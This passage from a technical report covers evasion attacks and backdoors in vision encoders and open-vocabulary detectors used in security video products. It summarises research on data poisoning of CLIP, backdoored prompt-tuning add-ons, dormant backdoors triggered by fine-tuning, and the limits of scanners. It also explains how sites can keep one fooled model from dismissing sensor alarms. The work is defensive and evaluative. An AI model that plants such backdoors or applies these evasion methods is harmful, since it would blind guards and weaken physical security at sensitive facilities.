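The testers would compute a pattern using only the public encoder, then stage the same events in front of all the products in a test area away from any working site. They would stage each event once with the patterned object, once with a plain object of the same size, and once with a similar-looking pattern that does not disturb the encoder. The plain object would show how much covering part of the person matters, and the harmless pattern would show whether any busy print has the same effect as the computed pattern. Repeating some events with the plain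 object would show how often a product changes its answer by chance.

Each product should use its own camera and settings, because these affect what reaches the encoder. Running the same recording through every product as well would separate the camera's effect from the model's. The test should measure what a guard would receive, whether that is a timely alert, a confirmed or rejected alarm, or a clip on the first page of search results.

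If the pattern caused misses in 45 per cent of events with the unchanged encoder, 40 per cent with fine-tuned copies and 5 per cent in the other two groups, that would support the shared-backbone argument. If the figure were 20 per cent in every group, the weakness would be real but would not come from the common encoder. If two products with identical encoders gave 45 and 3 per cent, the difference would come from how they prepare the picture or act on the result, and a site could copy the better design. Testers would need about 200 independent events for each rate to distinguish a miss rate of 10 per cent from one of 20 per cent with reasonable confidence, so a dozen walks past a camera would not be enough.

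The testers also need to choose source encoders carefully. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026), which used 240,000 altered images to study transfer between detectors of AI-generated pictures, found that testing with one source model, or averaging over several, can substantially understate a target's vulnerability. If patterns from three encoders cause misses in 10, 15 and 70 per cent of events, the average is about 32 per cent, but an attacker who finds the third encoder can cause misses in 70 per cent. The testers should therefore report the worst result for each product as well as the average.

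The testers should also keep the objects and repeat the test after each vendor's next model update. A sharp fall in the miss rates would support the rival view about updates, especially if a new pattern computed from the updated public encoder did no better than the old one. The testers can publish the rates for each group and give the patterns only to the vendors, who need them to check that a fix works.

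## Backdoors planted in shared models

An attacker plants a backdoor by tampering with a model's training data, its weights or a part added to it. This creates a new weakness, whereas evasion exploits one that the unaltered model already has. The altered model behaves normally until the trigger appears, such as a particular pattern in view.

Ordinary tests therefore reveal very little about backdoors. If a model makes no false matches over a long run of harmless footage, testers can estimate an upper limit on its false-match rate, because the test objects resemble what the camera will see later. They can't estimate such a limit for a backdoor if none of the clips contains the trigger, because adding more clips like these reveals nothing more about it.

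Researchers describe a backdoor by the model's accuracy on clean pictures and by the attack's success rate when the trigger is present. The simplest success rate counts every picture with the trigger that gets the label the attacker wants, including pictures that would have got it anyway. Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026), in *Poison-then-Hide*, also report a stricter measure:

$$\text{flip rate}=\frac{\text{pictures from other classes whose label changes to the attacker's choice}}{\text{all pictures from other classes}}$$

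Suppose a verifier receives 100 clips of real intruders and rejects 30 without a trigger and 90 with one. The simple success rate is 90 per cent, but if those 90 include the original 30, the trigger changed only 60 answers. The difference can be large when a model has only two possible answers, as in an alarm check. On medical images labelled "tumour" or "no tumour", one older attack had a simple success rate of 57 per cent and a flip rate of 2 per cent.

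### One altered file, many products

Every vendor that downloads a backdoored model file gets the backdoor, whereas whether an evasion attack transfers between products depends on how similar their models are. *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (2026) notes that developers typically put CLIP into VLMs and retrieval systems as a frozen encoder, leaving its weights unchanged. A trigger that shifts an image's embedding towards another concept could therefore affect both a search product and an alarm checker.

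An attacker may not need access to the model to plant a backdoor. According to *The Platonic Defense* (2026), Carlini and Terzis first showed that poisoned training data could plant one in this kind of encoder, and later researchers altered the encoder's weights directly. In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) repeated the data attack on CLIP models and found that poisoning 0.01 per cent of the training pictures could be enough, which was roughly 230 of their 2.3 million or so captioned pictures. Developers of public models often collect far more pictures than they could inspect by hand.

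Attackers can also plant backdoors in small add-ons to a model. A developer can adapt a large model by prompt tuning, which leaves its weights unchanged and trains a short list of extra numbers that the model processes along with the operator's words or the picture. Some versions also train a small network that adjusts these numbers for each picture. The add-on is easy to make and share, and a buyer who checks only the large model will not notice if someone has tampered with the add-on.

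There is little sign of such attacks outside research so far. The US intelligence research agency IARPA ran a programme on backdoors, which it calls trojans. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) state that hidden triggers are not currently being seen in the wild. The programme's detectors found no coordinated attack among the models they examined from public repositories, but this is only moderately reassuring because the detectors can miss backdoors. Attackers have already used the repositories for a cruder kind of attack, uploading models that run malicious code on the user's computer.

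### Backdoors in open-vocabulary detectors

*Backdoor Attacks on Open Vocabulary Object Detectors via Multi-Modal Prompt Tuning* (Raj and Arora, 2026), published at the AAAI conference, is the first study of backdoors in open-vocabulary detectors. Raj and Arora consider a scenario in which a customer with a few hundred labelled images pays an outside company to adapt a detector, and the company plants a backdoor in it. They tested two open-vocabulary detectors, Grounding DINO and GLIP, on six small image datasets.

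One type of backdoor made the detector give an object the wrong label, and the other made it miss the object. The table shows the results for Grounding DINO. All figures except the success rates are average precision. The second column is for the detectors with the wrong-label backdoor.

| Pictures | All classes, clean pictures: before → after tuning | Wrong label: success rate | Class that should vanish: clean → with trigger |
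|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 61.5 → 64.9 | 79% | 83.5 → 6.8 |
| Aquarium animals | 28.3 → 48.0 | 88% | 51.4 → 3.6 |
| Views from a drone | 15.1 → 46.0 | 83% | 39.8 → 35.2 |
| Shellfish | 48.9 → 58.5 | 75% | 58.4 → 6.9 |
| People and dogs, thermal camera | 54.2 → 78.2 | 92% | 63.9 → 24.6 |
| Mushrooms | 65.8 → 90.2 | 100% | 80.4 → 26.3 |

The tuning did adapt the detector to the customer's pictures, so the customer would have been pleased with it. Comparing it with an honest supplier's detector would not have done much to reveal the backdoor. On the vehicle pictures, two detectors tuned without a backdoor scored 64.0 and 66.8, and the one with the backdoor scored 64.9.

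The thermal images are the closest to security work. On these, the trigger reduced Grounding DINO's score for detecting people from 63.9 to 24.6 and GLIP's from 63.5 to 3.0. In the main results for GLIP, attacks meant to produce a wrong label had success rates between 84 and 100 per cent on all six datasets.

When the attack aimed to make objects disappear, its success rate with Grounding DINO was 100 per cent on five of the six collections, but Raj and Arora warn that this number is misleading. An object counts as gone if the detector doesn't report it with enough confidence, even if it would have gone unreported without the trigger. A weaker comparison attack also "succeeded" 100 per cent of the time on the vehicles, even though its trigger left average precision unchanged at 78.6. The drop in average precision is better evidence, and it shows a strong effect in most rows of the table but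 hardly any on the drone pictures.

The test sets were small, with 41 pictures in the thermal set and only five in the mushroom set. Raj and Arora also added the triggers digitally, so the results don't show how well a printed trigger would work in front of a camera.

The researchers tried three defences that a user could apply without changing the model. One blanked out half of each picture at random, which lowered the wrong-label success rate on vehicles from 79 to 63 per cent but also cut average precision on clean pictures from 64.9 to 43.9. Another was PAD, the filter that sometimes covered people in the patch tests. It again hid parts of the real objects, and the success rate rose from 48 to 50 per cent in a separate test.

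Rewording the prompt worked better in one case. Changing "bus" to "buses" left the attack's success rate at 71 per cent, but changing it to "a bus" reduced the rate to 4 per cent and lowered average precision on clean pictures by only two points. Raj and Arora suspect that the backdoor had become tied to the exact word and that an attacker could avoid this by preparing for several wordings. A site could still run a second wording with little extra computation and check the cases where the results differ.

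### Does a vendor's own training remove a backdoor?

Vendors get some protection from backdoors if they fine-tune every public model on their own footage and test the result before selling it. Jin and colleagues cite an older backdoor whose success rate fell from 99 per cent to zero when the user retrained all the layers, and in their own tests several earlier attacks mostly failed after fine-tuning.

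Other backdoors survive fine-tuning on clean data. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (2025) reports an average attack success rate of 94 per cent after fine-tuning a backdoored CLIP encoder on 30,000 clean pictures. *BackdoorIDS* (2026) notes that an attack called BadCLIP showed the limits of CleanCLIP, a defence that relies on clean fine-tuning.

Jin and colleagues built a backdoor that stays dormant until a user fine-tunes the model. In one test, a ResNet-50 encoder responded to the trigger in 0.01 per cent of pictures before fine-tuning and in 87 per cent after fine-tuning on clean data. A vendor could therefore scan the public model, find nothing, and then activate the backdoor by fine-tuning the model.

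The attack was weaker on the types of encoder that current products are more likely to use. When the buyer's aerial photographs came from a different collection than the attacker's, the flip rate was 87 per cent for ResNet-50, 49 per cent for CLIP and 40 per cent for DINOv2. In a single run on a small encoder, the backdoor still activated after light fine-tuning, with a simple success rate of 55 per cent.

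The main limit is that the attacker has to guess what the buyer will use the model for. When Jin and colleagues prepared a backdoor for photographs of house numbers and the buyer trained on handwritten digits instead, the flip rate fell from 45 per cent to 0.04. This protects a buyer with an unusual task, but an attacker can easily guess that a model for security cameras will be used to detect people and vehicles.

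Fine-tuning therefore protects less well against backdoors than against evasion attacks computed on the public encoder, because an attacker who plants a backdoor can prepare for fine-tuning.

### Scanning a model for backdoors

The IARPA programme settled on two ways to examine a finished model. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights. It is fast, but Reese and colleagues found that it worked best on small models with known clean and altered examples for comparison, and much less well on large ones. Trigger inversion searches for an input that makes the model misbehave as a backdoor would. It needs more computing power but was arguably more successful.

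Jindal, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *CLIP-Inspector*, apply trigger inversion to CLIP models adapted by prompt tuning. Scanners that look for an altered encoder miss a backdoor in the add-on, because the encoder is unchanged. CLIP-Inspector tests the assembled model instead. For each class on a list, it searches for a faint change that pushes unrelated pictures into that class, then computes

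$$S(c)=z_{\text{success}}(c)-z_{\text{loss}}(c)$$

Here $z$ is the number of standard deviations from the average over all classes, and a lower loss means the search went better. A class scores 5 if its success is three standard deviations above average and its loss is two below. The program flags the model if one class's score is at least two standard deviations above the average score.

CLIP-Inspector correctly classified 47 of 50 models. It missed two of the 40 with a backdoor and wrongly flagged one of the 10 clean ones. The share of its flags that are correct depends on how common backdoors are. If one model in 1,000 had a backdoor, a scanner that caught 95 per cent of them and wrongly flagged 10 per cent of clean models would give about 105 false alarms for each backdoor it found. Ten clean models are also too few to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely. A flag is therefore a reason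 to investigate, and Jindal and colleagues recommend human review.

Jin and colleagues tried seven defences against their dormant backdoor, and CLIP-Inspector did best by far. It flagged all five backdoored CLIP models, and its repair cut the success rate to about 2 per cent while keeping accuracy at 95 per cent. The other six did much worse in tests on ResNet-50:

- Two general scanners, Neural Cleanse and DECREE, found nothing in five dormant models. After fine-tuning, Neural Cleanse flagged one of the five but suspected the wrong classes.
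- Removing little-used neurons from a fine-tuned model lowered the success rate from 87 to 20 per cent, but accuracy fell from 93 to 62. More clean training restored the accuracy and raised the success rate to 48 per cent.
- A repair method called MIMIC brought the success rate below 4 per cent, but further clean training raised it again, in one case to 47 per cent.
- MARTINI, another repair method, left a success rate of about 82 per cent after clean training.
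- DeDe, which filters incoming pictures, rejected at least 79 per cent of the clean ones.

A repaired model thus needs another scan after any further training. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem.

CLIP-Inspector needs full access to the weights, which a vendor may refuse, and a list of classes that an attacker might target. A free-text search has no fixed list, so the tester would have to choose words such as "person" and "vehicle". *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* also describes how an attacker can make the trigger imitate one particular picture instead of a class. Jindal and colleagues have not tested triggers made of ordinary objects. They designed the method for CLIP, so its results do not carry over to Grounding DINO.

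Scanners can also find weaknesses that nobody planted. Huang and colleagues found 798 similar pictures of birthday cakes with the same caption in a public dataset. They searched a public CLIP model trained on a larger dataset of the same kind and recovered a pattern that changed the model's answer on 98.9 per cent of test pictures. They call this an unintentional backdoor. The success rate alone doesn't prove that the repeated pictures created it, because this kind of search can also find a pattern that fools a clean model, but the repetition makes their explanation plausible. The weakness is real whatever its cause, but a positive scan doesn't prove sabotage.

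The developer of a model has an option that the buyer usually lacks, which is to check the training data. Huang and colleagues found that poisoned pictures have unusually distant neighbours among the embeddings. One of their scores divides a picture's distance to its $k$-th nearest neighbour by the same distance for each of its neighbours, and takes the average:

$$\text{score}(q)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o}\frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)}$$

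If the distance is 0.6 for the picture $q$ and 0.2 for every neighbour $o$, the score is 3, and the picture is suspicious. With a ResNet-50 encoder, a poisoned picture scored higher than a clean one at least 97 per cent of the time. With a transformer, this fell to as low as 71 per cent for one attack. Using a related score, the team removed the most suspicious 10 per cent of the data and retrained the model. Most attacks then succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time, and the model lost little accuracy. Checking a dataset of millions of pictures took 15 minutes on four large processors, so a buyer can reasonably ask whether the developer ran this check.

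### What a buyer can check

The checks below reduce the number of people who could have planted a backdoor and make later tampering easier to notice.

| Check | What it can establish | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the weights: publisher, exact version, download source, and everyone who has changed them since | Who had the opportunity to alter the model | Whether anyone did, and whether the training data were clean |
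| Hash of every model file, compared with the publisher's own | The file is the one the publisher released | Whether the released file already had a backdoor |
| Supplier, version and hash of every add-on, including tuned prompts | Which companies the site is trusting, and whether an add-on has changed | How the add-on behaves when a trigger appears |
| The same test clips after every update | Whether ordinary performance has changed | Any response to a trigger that is not in the clips |
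| An independent scan of the finished model | Some types of backdoor | Whether other types remain, and whether a weakness was deliberate |

The buyer should get the file's hash directly from the publisher, because someone who replaces a file on a download page may also be able to replace the hash next to it. The buyer should also check the model's exact name. Reese and colleagues describe a demonstration in which researchers offered a tampered model under a name that users could easily mistake for the real one.

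Fine-tuning changes a model's hash, so the finished file won't match the public original. The vendor can give the hash of the file it started from, say who did the training and on what data, and digitally sign the finished file so that the site can detect later changes. The scan should cover the finished version with all its add-ons, since a scan of the original would miss a backdoored prompt or a dormant backdoor activated by the vendor's training.

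Updates can make these records out of date without anyone at the site noticing. Axis's search, for example, checks for new models once a week. A high-security site could ask its vendor for the new hashes and the list of changes before it installs an update, and compare the old and new versions on the standard clips. These tests belong with the wider acceptance tests of the site's alarms.

A site should also keep a copy of every model and add-on it has used, with the dates of use. If researchers later find a backdoor in a public model, the site can work out which of its products contained it and for how long. It can then run the recordings from that period through a different model.

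## Designing and testing a site so that one fooled model does not cancel an alarm

A site can check where every model came from, choose models with the best available defences, and still install one that an intruder can fool. The guards will then learn of the intrusion only if another safeguard detects the intruder and the fooled model cannot cancel that safeguard's alarm.

A second safeguard adds little if it fails in the same situations as the first. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several safeguards fail together for one reason, such as a power cut, fog in front of every camera, or a weakness in a vision encoder that two products share.

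### How a shared cause affects two checks

Suppose two checks each miss 10 per cent of intrusions, and either one can raise the alarm. (The numbers in this and the other site examples below are invented.) If the checks fail independently, both miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent. But if half of each check's misses come from a cause that defeats both checks, both miss 5 per cent of intrusions for that reason. Their remaining misses overlap by chance in another 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 per cent, for a total of 5.25 per cent. Out of 10,000 intrusions, the two checks together miss 525 instead of 100.

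For any two checks with the same miss rate $p$, the calculation is approximately

$$P(\text{both miss})=\beta p+\big((1-\beta)p\big)^2$$

where $\beta$ is the part of each check's misses that has a shared cause. Adding more checks of the same kind cannot bring the result below $\beta p$. A third check with the same shared cause would lower 5.25 per cent only to about 5.01. A much worse sensor that misses 30 per cent of intrusions, but for unrelated reasons, would lower it to about 1.6 per cent.

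An attack on two products that share a backbone can raise both the miss rate, $p$, and the fraction of misses with a shared cause, $\beta$. If a pattern makes each product miss 60 per cent of intrusions, and 90 per cent of those misses have a shared cause, about 54 per cent of intrusions are missed by both products. If the second product instead has an encoder that the pattern does not affect, and still misses 10 per cent of intrusions independently, only 6 per cent are missed by both.

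A site can estimate $\beta$ by running both products on the same events. If each product misses 100 of 1,000 events, and 52 of these are missed by both, about half the misses have a shared cause. However, an estimate from ordinary footage mostly reflects misses caused by darkness, fog and small figures. It can be far too low for an attack on an encoder that both products share, so testers also need to count the events that both products miss under attack.

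Different brand names are poor evidence of a low $\beta$. De Peralta and Hutton (2026), in *Use of AI/ML to Assess Cyber Vulnerabilities*, warn that buying from different vendors does not guarantee diversity and may hide common-cause failures. They study digital devices in reactors, but the reasoning applies equally to video products. Their project examines lists of each device's hardware and software components, but vendors may refuse to share these lists as proprietary.

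How a site connects its checks matters as much as how they overlap. The table uses the same two checks, each missing 10 per cent of intrusions.

| Misses with a shared cause | Lost if either check can raise the alarm | Lost if either check can cancel the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 19% |
| Half | 5.25% | 14.75% |
| All | 10% | 10% |

A site where either of two checks can raise the alarm misses no more intrusions than one where either can cancel it, even when both checks fail for exactly the same reason. However, it also receives the false alarms of both checks.

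### Letting a model rank alarms but not dismiss them

The simplest change is to let the VLM sort alarms without removing any. In software such as NVIDIA's blueprint, a site could move alarms with the verdict "rejected" down the guard's list but leave them open. Someone still has to look at every alarm, so this saves little work.

A wrong ranking also causes delays. If 30 alarms are waiting and each takes 20 seconds to check, the last one waits almost ten minutes. In the earlier example, the intruder was eight minutes from the target, and the response force's journey left only three minutes for everything else. The software should therefore move any sensor alarm to the top of the list after a set time, such as one minute. This works only if alarms arrive no faster than the guards can check them. At 20 seconds per alarm, one guard can check 180 an hour.

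### Showing guards the video as well as the summary

Guards who see only a VLM's summary cannot correct its mistakes. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) recommends more direct evidence in its guidance on perimeter alarms at commercial nuclear plants. According to *Topical Report for DMA* (Horowitz, 2026), the guidance accepts two ways of assessing an alarm. Either fixed cameras show the alarm station a recording of what triggered the alarm and of the period just before it, or guards at fixed posts make the assessment.

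A written summary can still influence someone who watches the video. A guard who has just read "worker repairing fence" may see a repair in an unclear clip, much as the Y-12 officers mistook the trespassers' hammering for maintenance. The software can reduce this risk by hiding the summary until the guard has watched the video and made a judgement. A site can measure the influence by showing guards the same clips with a correct summary, a wrong summary or no summary.

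The main burden is staff time. At 20 seconds each, 400 alarms a day take about 2.2 hours of close attention, spread over every shift.

### Adding a second model from a different family

A site that lets models dismiss alarms can require two of them to agree first. Suppose each model rejects 80 per cent of nuisance alarms and wrongly rejects 10 per cent of true ones. If their errors are independent, requiring agreement raises the number of nuisance alarms that reach guards from 20 to 36 in every 100, but cuts the number of true alarms wrongly rejected from 10 to 1 in every 100.

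If half the wrong rejections have a shared cause, the two models lose 5.25 per cent of true alarms, as in the earlier calculation. Choosing a model with a different encoder and different training should reduce the overlap, but the same misleading text or blurred picture from one camera may still fool both models. The site must also pay for the extra computing and test and update two models.

### The price of refusing all filtering

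Sending every alarm to a guard would be the safest rule against a fooled model, but too many nuisance alarms wear guards down until they miss real ones, which was also the argument for a verifier in the earlier calculation. Sandia National Laboratories (2024) describes a test in which radar and video analytics produced over 150,000 nuisance alarms between July and December, or about 800 a day. Sandia gives the same count for a 28-hour test in a desert, so one of the two periods may be a mistake, but at either rate a guard could not check each alarm properly.

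Average alarm rates can also hide surges of nuisance alarms during bad weather. *Plan for the Vulnerability Analysis of Deliberate Motion Analytics Algorithm* (Russell, 2025) shows a radar display from a brief rain shower with about 100 nuisance alarms and one real one. A guard who spent 20 seconds on each would need more than half an hour to check them all. By comparison, the NRC's design goal is at most one nuisance alarm and one false alarm per zone per day. Its guidance defines a false alarm as one whose cause nobody can identify.

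A site can limit which alarms a verifier may dismiss. Suppose a fence sensor detects 95 per cent of intrusions and a radar detects 90 per cent, and the two fail independently. Both detect 85.5 per cent of intrusions, and exactly one detects 14 per cent. Suppose also that the verifier confirms 90 per cent of true alarms normally and 40 per cent under attack.

| What the verifier may dismiss | Intrusions whose alarm reaches a guard, normally | Under attack on the verifier |
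|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Only alarms from a single sensor | 98.1% | 91.1% |
| Any alarm | 89.6% | 39.8% |

Under the middle rule, the verifier can still remove many nuisance alarms, because the radar may not report an intruder when an animal touches the fence. A storm that sets off both sensors would still flood the guards with false alarms. The rule protects the site only if the two sensors fail for different reasons.

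Guards can also review a random sample of dismissed alarms to learn how often the verifier wrongly dismisses one. Reviewing 5 per cent will show this over several weeks, but a single intruder whose alarm was dismissed would still have a 95 per cent chance of escaping review.

The cost of the system should include these extra sensors, guards and tests. In *Balancing Innovation and Nuclear Security for AI and IoT Technologies*, Case Lackner and Zarka (2026) recommend that nuclear operators include the necessary physical and cyber security measures when they weigh the costs and benefits of AI.

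### Deliberate Motion Analytics: combining different kinds of sensor

Sandia and the company Management Sciences developed Deliberate Motion Analytics (DMA), a filter that relies on movement instead of a description of the scene. DMA combines signals from several sensors, such as radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and video. It matches the signals by place and time, joins them into tracks, and raises an alarm when a track shows deliberate movement towards the site. Rain and moving grass also produce many signals, but these seldom form such a track.

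Radar and lidar do not use CLIP's vision encoder, so a pattern computed to disturb that encoder has no obvious way to affect them. Different sensors can also compensate for each other's physical limits. Russell gives the example of a camera facing the sun, which may miss an intruder that radar would detect.

In a test beyond a perimeter fence, DMA detected people walking, running and crawling in two ways, in all 35 attempts at each. Russell (2026), in *Security Systems of the Future for SMRs and Microreactors*, converts each result to a sensing probability of 92 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. Another 576 tests simulated the perimeter of a small modular reactor, and Russell reports that DMA exceeded the US Department of Energy's perimeter requirements there too. Russell estimates that the design would cost 40 per cent less than a traditional one.

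Sandia's drone tests give some evidence on whether different sensors fail independently. The team fused each of three radars with a passive radio-frequency sensor that detected only 25 per cent of drones by itself. If the sensors failed independently and DMA kept every detection, the miss rates would simply multiply. For a radar that detects 54 per cent, the expected result would be

$$1-(1-0.54)(1-0.25)=0.655$$

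The table compares this prediction with the rates that Russell reports.

| Radar | Detected by radar alone | Predicted for the pair | Detected by the pair with DMA | Nuisance alarms a day: radar alone → with DMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 23% | 42% | 42% | 60 → 2 |
| B | 54% | 66% | 67% | 509 → 4 |
| C | 80% | 85% | 88% | 33 → 2 |

The results are close to what independent sensors would give, and DMA removed most of the nuisance alarms without lowering detection. The evidence is limited because the series had only 95 drone flights under ordinary conditions, and nobody tried to defeat the algorithm.

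DMA still leaves a shared cause of failure, because one program processes all the sensors' signals. The program decides when one sensor's signal is enough and when several must agree, so a flaw in it could discard a sensor's correct detection. Sandia discussed its results with the NRC in July 2024, which asked for a vulnerability assessment to look for unacceptable weaknesses that the earlier tests had not revealed.

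Under Russell's plan, specialists from several agencies would try to pass through the detection zone unnoticed. Russell calls the NRC's participation critical. The team would then work out whether each failure came from a sensor or from DMA itself. The plan covers only physical attacks because the software was not yet ready for a cyber assessment.

In April 2026, Russell expected the assessment to be complete in June. A brief search found no published outcome, but vulnerabilities may have been found without being published, because the plan expected them to be classified. Commercialisation of DMA is not due to finish until September 2028. Horowitz concludes that commercial plants could use DMA for detection and assessment if they carried out performance tests and obtained several exemptions from current rules or approved alternatives to them.

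### What thirty successes in thirty tests prove

The NRC's guidance gives a clear target for perimeter sensors, which is a 90 per cent probability of detection with 95 per cent confidence. One accepted way to show this is to detect the intruder in 30 tests out of 30. A system that really detects only 90 per cent of intrusions would pass with a probability of

$$0.9^{30}\approx 0.042$$

or about 4 per cent. A perfect score is therefore good evidence that the true rate is above 90 per cent, provided the tests are independent and resemble real intrusions.

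Repeated attempts weaken that evidence. If a supplier runs the 30 tests five times and reports only the best run, a system with a true detection rate of 90 per cent has about a 20 per cent chance of producing a perfect score. Even a system that detects 99 per cent of intrusions passes a single run only 74 per cent of the time. The supplier should therefore report every run and what it changed after each failure.

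Plants may instead run one performance test a week and aim for 50 detections in 52 weeks. At 95 per cent confidence, that result supports a detection rate of about 88 per cent, slightly lower than the rate supported by 30 detections in 30 tests. But weekly testing covers a full year of weather, which can affect camera performance.

Neither method tests a VLM that can dismiss alarms after a sensor raises them. Horowitz notes that the NRC uses "detection" for what the Department of Energy calls sensing, and treats assessment separately. A fence sensor could therefore pass all 30 tests even if the VLM discarded some of the resulting alarms. To include the VLM in the test, testers have to count the alarms that reach a guard in time.

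### Comparing products fairly

Baweja and colleagues' survey of nuclear security experts describes one closely related test, in which an expert led an evaluation of commercial video analytics against simulated intrusions at a perimeter with detection and assessment equipment. The expert found some aspects easy to test, but said that comparing true and false positive rates across products required careful methodology. Baweja and colleagues give no results and do not say whether any product used a foundation model.

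Sensitivity settings are one reason products are hard to compare. Product A might detect 95 per cent of intrusions with 40 false alarms a day, while product B detects 90 per cent with two. If a tester raised B's sensitivity until it also gave 40 false alarms a day, B might detect more than A. Testers should compare detection rates at the same false alarm rate, or report both rates at several settings.

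Search, alerts and alarm checks need separate test results, because an average across all three can hide a serious failure in one. In this invented report, testers stage 200 intrusions in front of real cameras, once with a plain object and once with an object designed to disturb the model. The ranges in brackets are 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Function | What counts as a miss | Missed with plain object | Missed with attack object |
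|---|---|---|---|
| Search | The right clip is not on the first page | 6% (3–10%) | 30% (24–37%) |
| Alert | No alert before the deadline | 10% (7–15%) | 15% (11–21%) |
| Alarm check | The model rejects a true alarm or answers too late | 8% (5–13%) | 45% (38–52%) |

Reporting only the average miss rate under attack, 30 per cent, would hide how badly the alarm check performs. The attack may still have affected alerts even though the two intervals overlap. The testers staged each event in both versions, so they can count the events whose result changed. If the attack object turned 12 detections into misses and two misses into detections, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven only about 1 per cent of the time.

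The report also needs false-alarm rates from long recordings of normal activity, with and without the attack object in view, because the object might make the model miss intruders, raise extra alarms, or both. Showing the same clips to trained guards would add a useful comparison, and one expert in the survey suggested creating scenarios that test AI against human capabilities.

Recorded or digitally altered video is useful for quick comparisons, but the final results should come from physical trials in a test area, for the reasons the patch tests showed. Such trials produce sensitive information, so Russell's plan numbers each test and records only whether the system detected it, while the descriptions of the tests may be classified. A supplier could publish its miss rates the same way, without explaining how to reproduce the misses.

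The NRC's draft update to its guidance would require both the plant operator and a qualified independent body, such as a national laboratory, to test new kinds of detection system. For VLM products, an independent tester would also reduce the temptation to choose a weak attack for the test.

### Repeating the tests after an update

Updating the model or changing the prompt, threshold or camera settings can alter any of these results. Running hundreds of physical trials after every change would be too expensive. Russell's plan uses a smaller set of baseline tests to confirm that the sensors and algorithm work. Testers repeat them after any change to the DMA software to check that detection and nuisance alarms have not worsened.

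A site could test its video models at two levels. After every update, it would replay a fixed set of clean and attacked recordings and stage a few walks past the cameras. It would repeat the full physical trials when the supplier replaced the detector, the vision encoder or the VLM. Until the new version passed, the site could keep using the old one, unless the update also fixed a serious security flaw.

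The fixed recordings gradually become less useful, because a supplier may tune its model to pass them and a new encoder may have different weaknesses. Testers should keep some clips secret from the supplier and compute new attacks against the updated model in the full trials.

### IAEA work on AI and physical protection

The IAEA is working on guidance that may eventually cover such systems. On 30 April 2025, it approved a research project on the computer security of AI in nuclear technologies. According to the IAEA's *Enhancing Computer Security of Artificial Intelligence Applications for Nuclear Technologies* (2025), the project will develop methods for finding vulnerabilities and protecting AI systems, and help facilities and countries become informed buyers. Digital Watch's *IAEA launches initiative to protect AI in nuclear facilities* gives 30 November 2025 as the deadline for research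 proposals. A brief search found no later updates or published results.

The project's description mentions data manipulation, the integrity of training data and the difficulty of understanding algorithms. These concerns fit backdoors better than evasion, which the description does not mention but is broad enough to include.

Regulators have not settled how to test such models either. At an IAEA conference on computer security in May 2026, panellists said that verifying "black box" models, whose decisions are hard to interpret, is a major challenge. VCDNP (2026), the Vienna research centre that organised the panel, reports that they also stressed the importance of IAEA research projects. In March 2026, the EU (2026) told the agency's Board of Governors that it would welcome a fuller account of the challenges and risks of using AI.

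The IAEA is revising its main recommendations on physical protection, which many countries use as a basis for their own rules. Experts reviewed the first drafts at a meeting in Vienna in October 2025, which the agency announced in *Technical Meeting on the Revision of Top Tier Nuclear Security Series Publications*. According to NTI's *Modernizing IAEA Recommendations for a Changing Security Landscape* (2026), the revision was still under way in February 2026, and its priorities include computer security and new technologies. A brief search found no final text.

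NTI, a US non-profit, proposes that the new recommendations call for protecting digital systems against compromise, including "cyberattack, manipulation or falsification", and encourage operators to consider emerging technologies for security. Neither proposal covers whether a model may dismiss an alarm. NTI argues that technical methods belong in the IAEA's lower-level guides, which the agency can update more quickly.

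That division makes sense for VLMs. The IAEA last revised the recommendations in 2010, and earlier revisions came between two and twelve years apart (Case Lackner, 2025, *Recommendations for the ongoing revision of IAEA NSS No 13*). Test instructions for a particular model would soon be out of date in such a document, but a rule that no single model may cancel a sensor's alarm would still apply after the model had changed.
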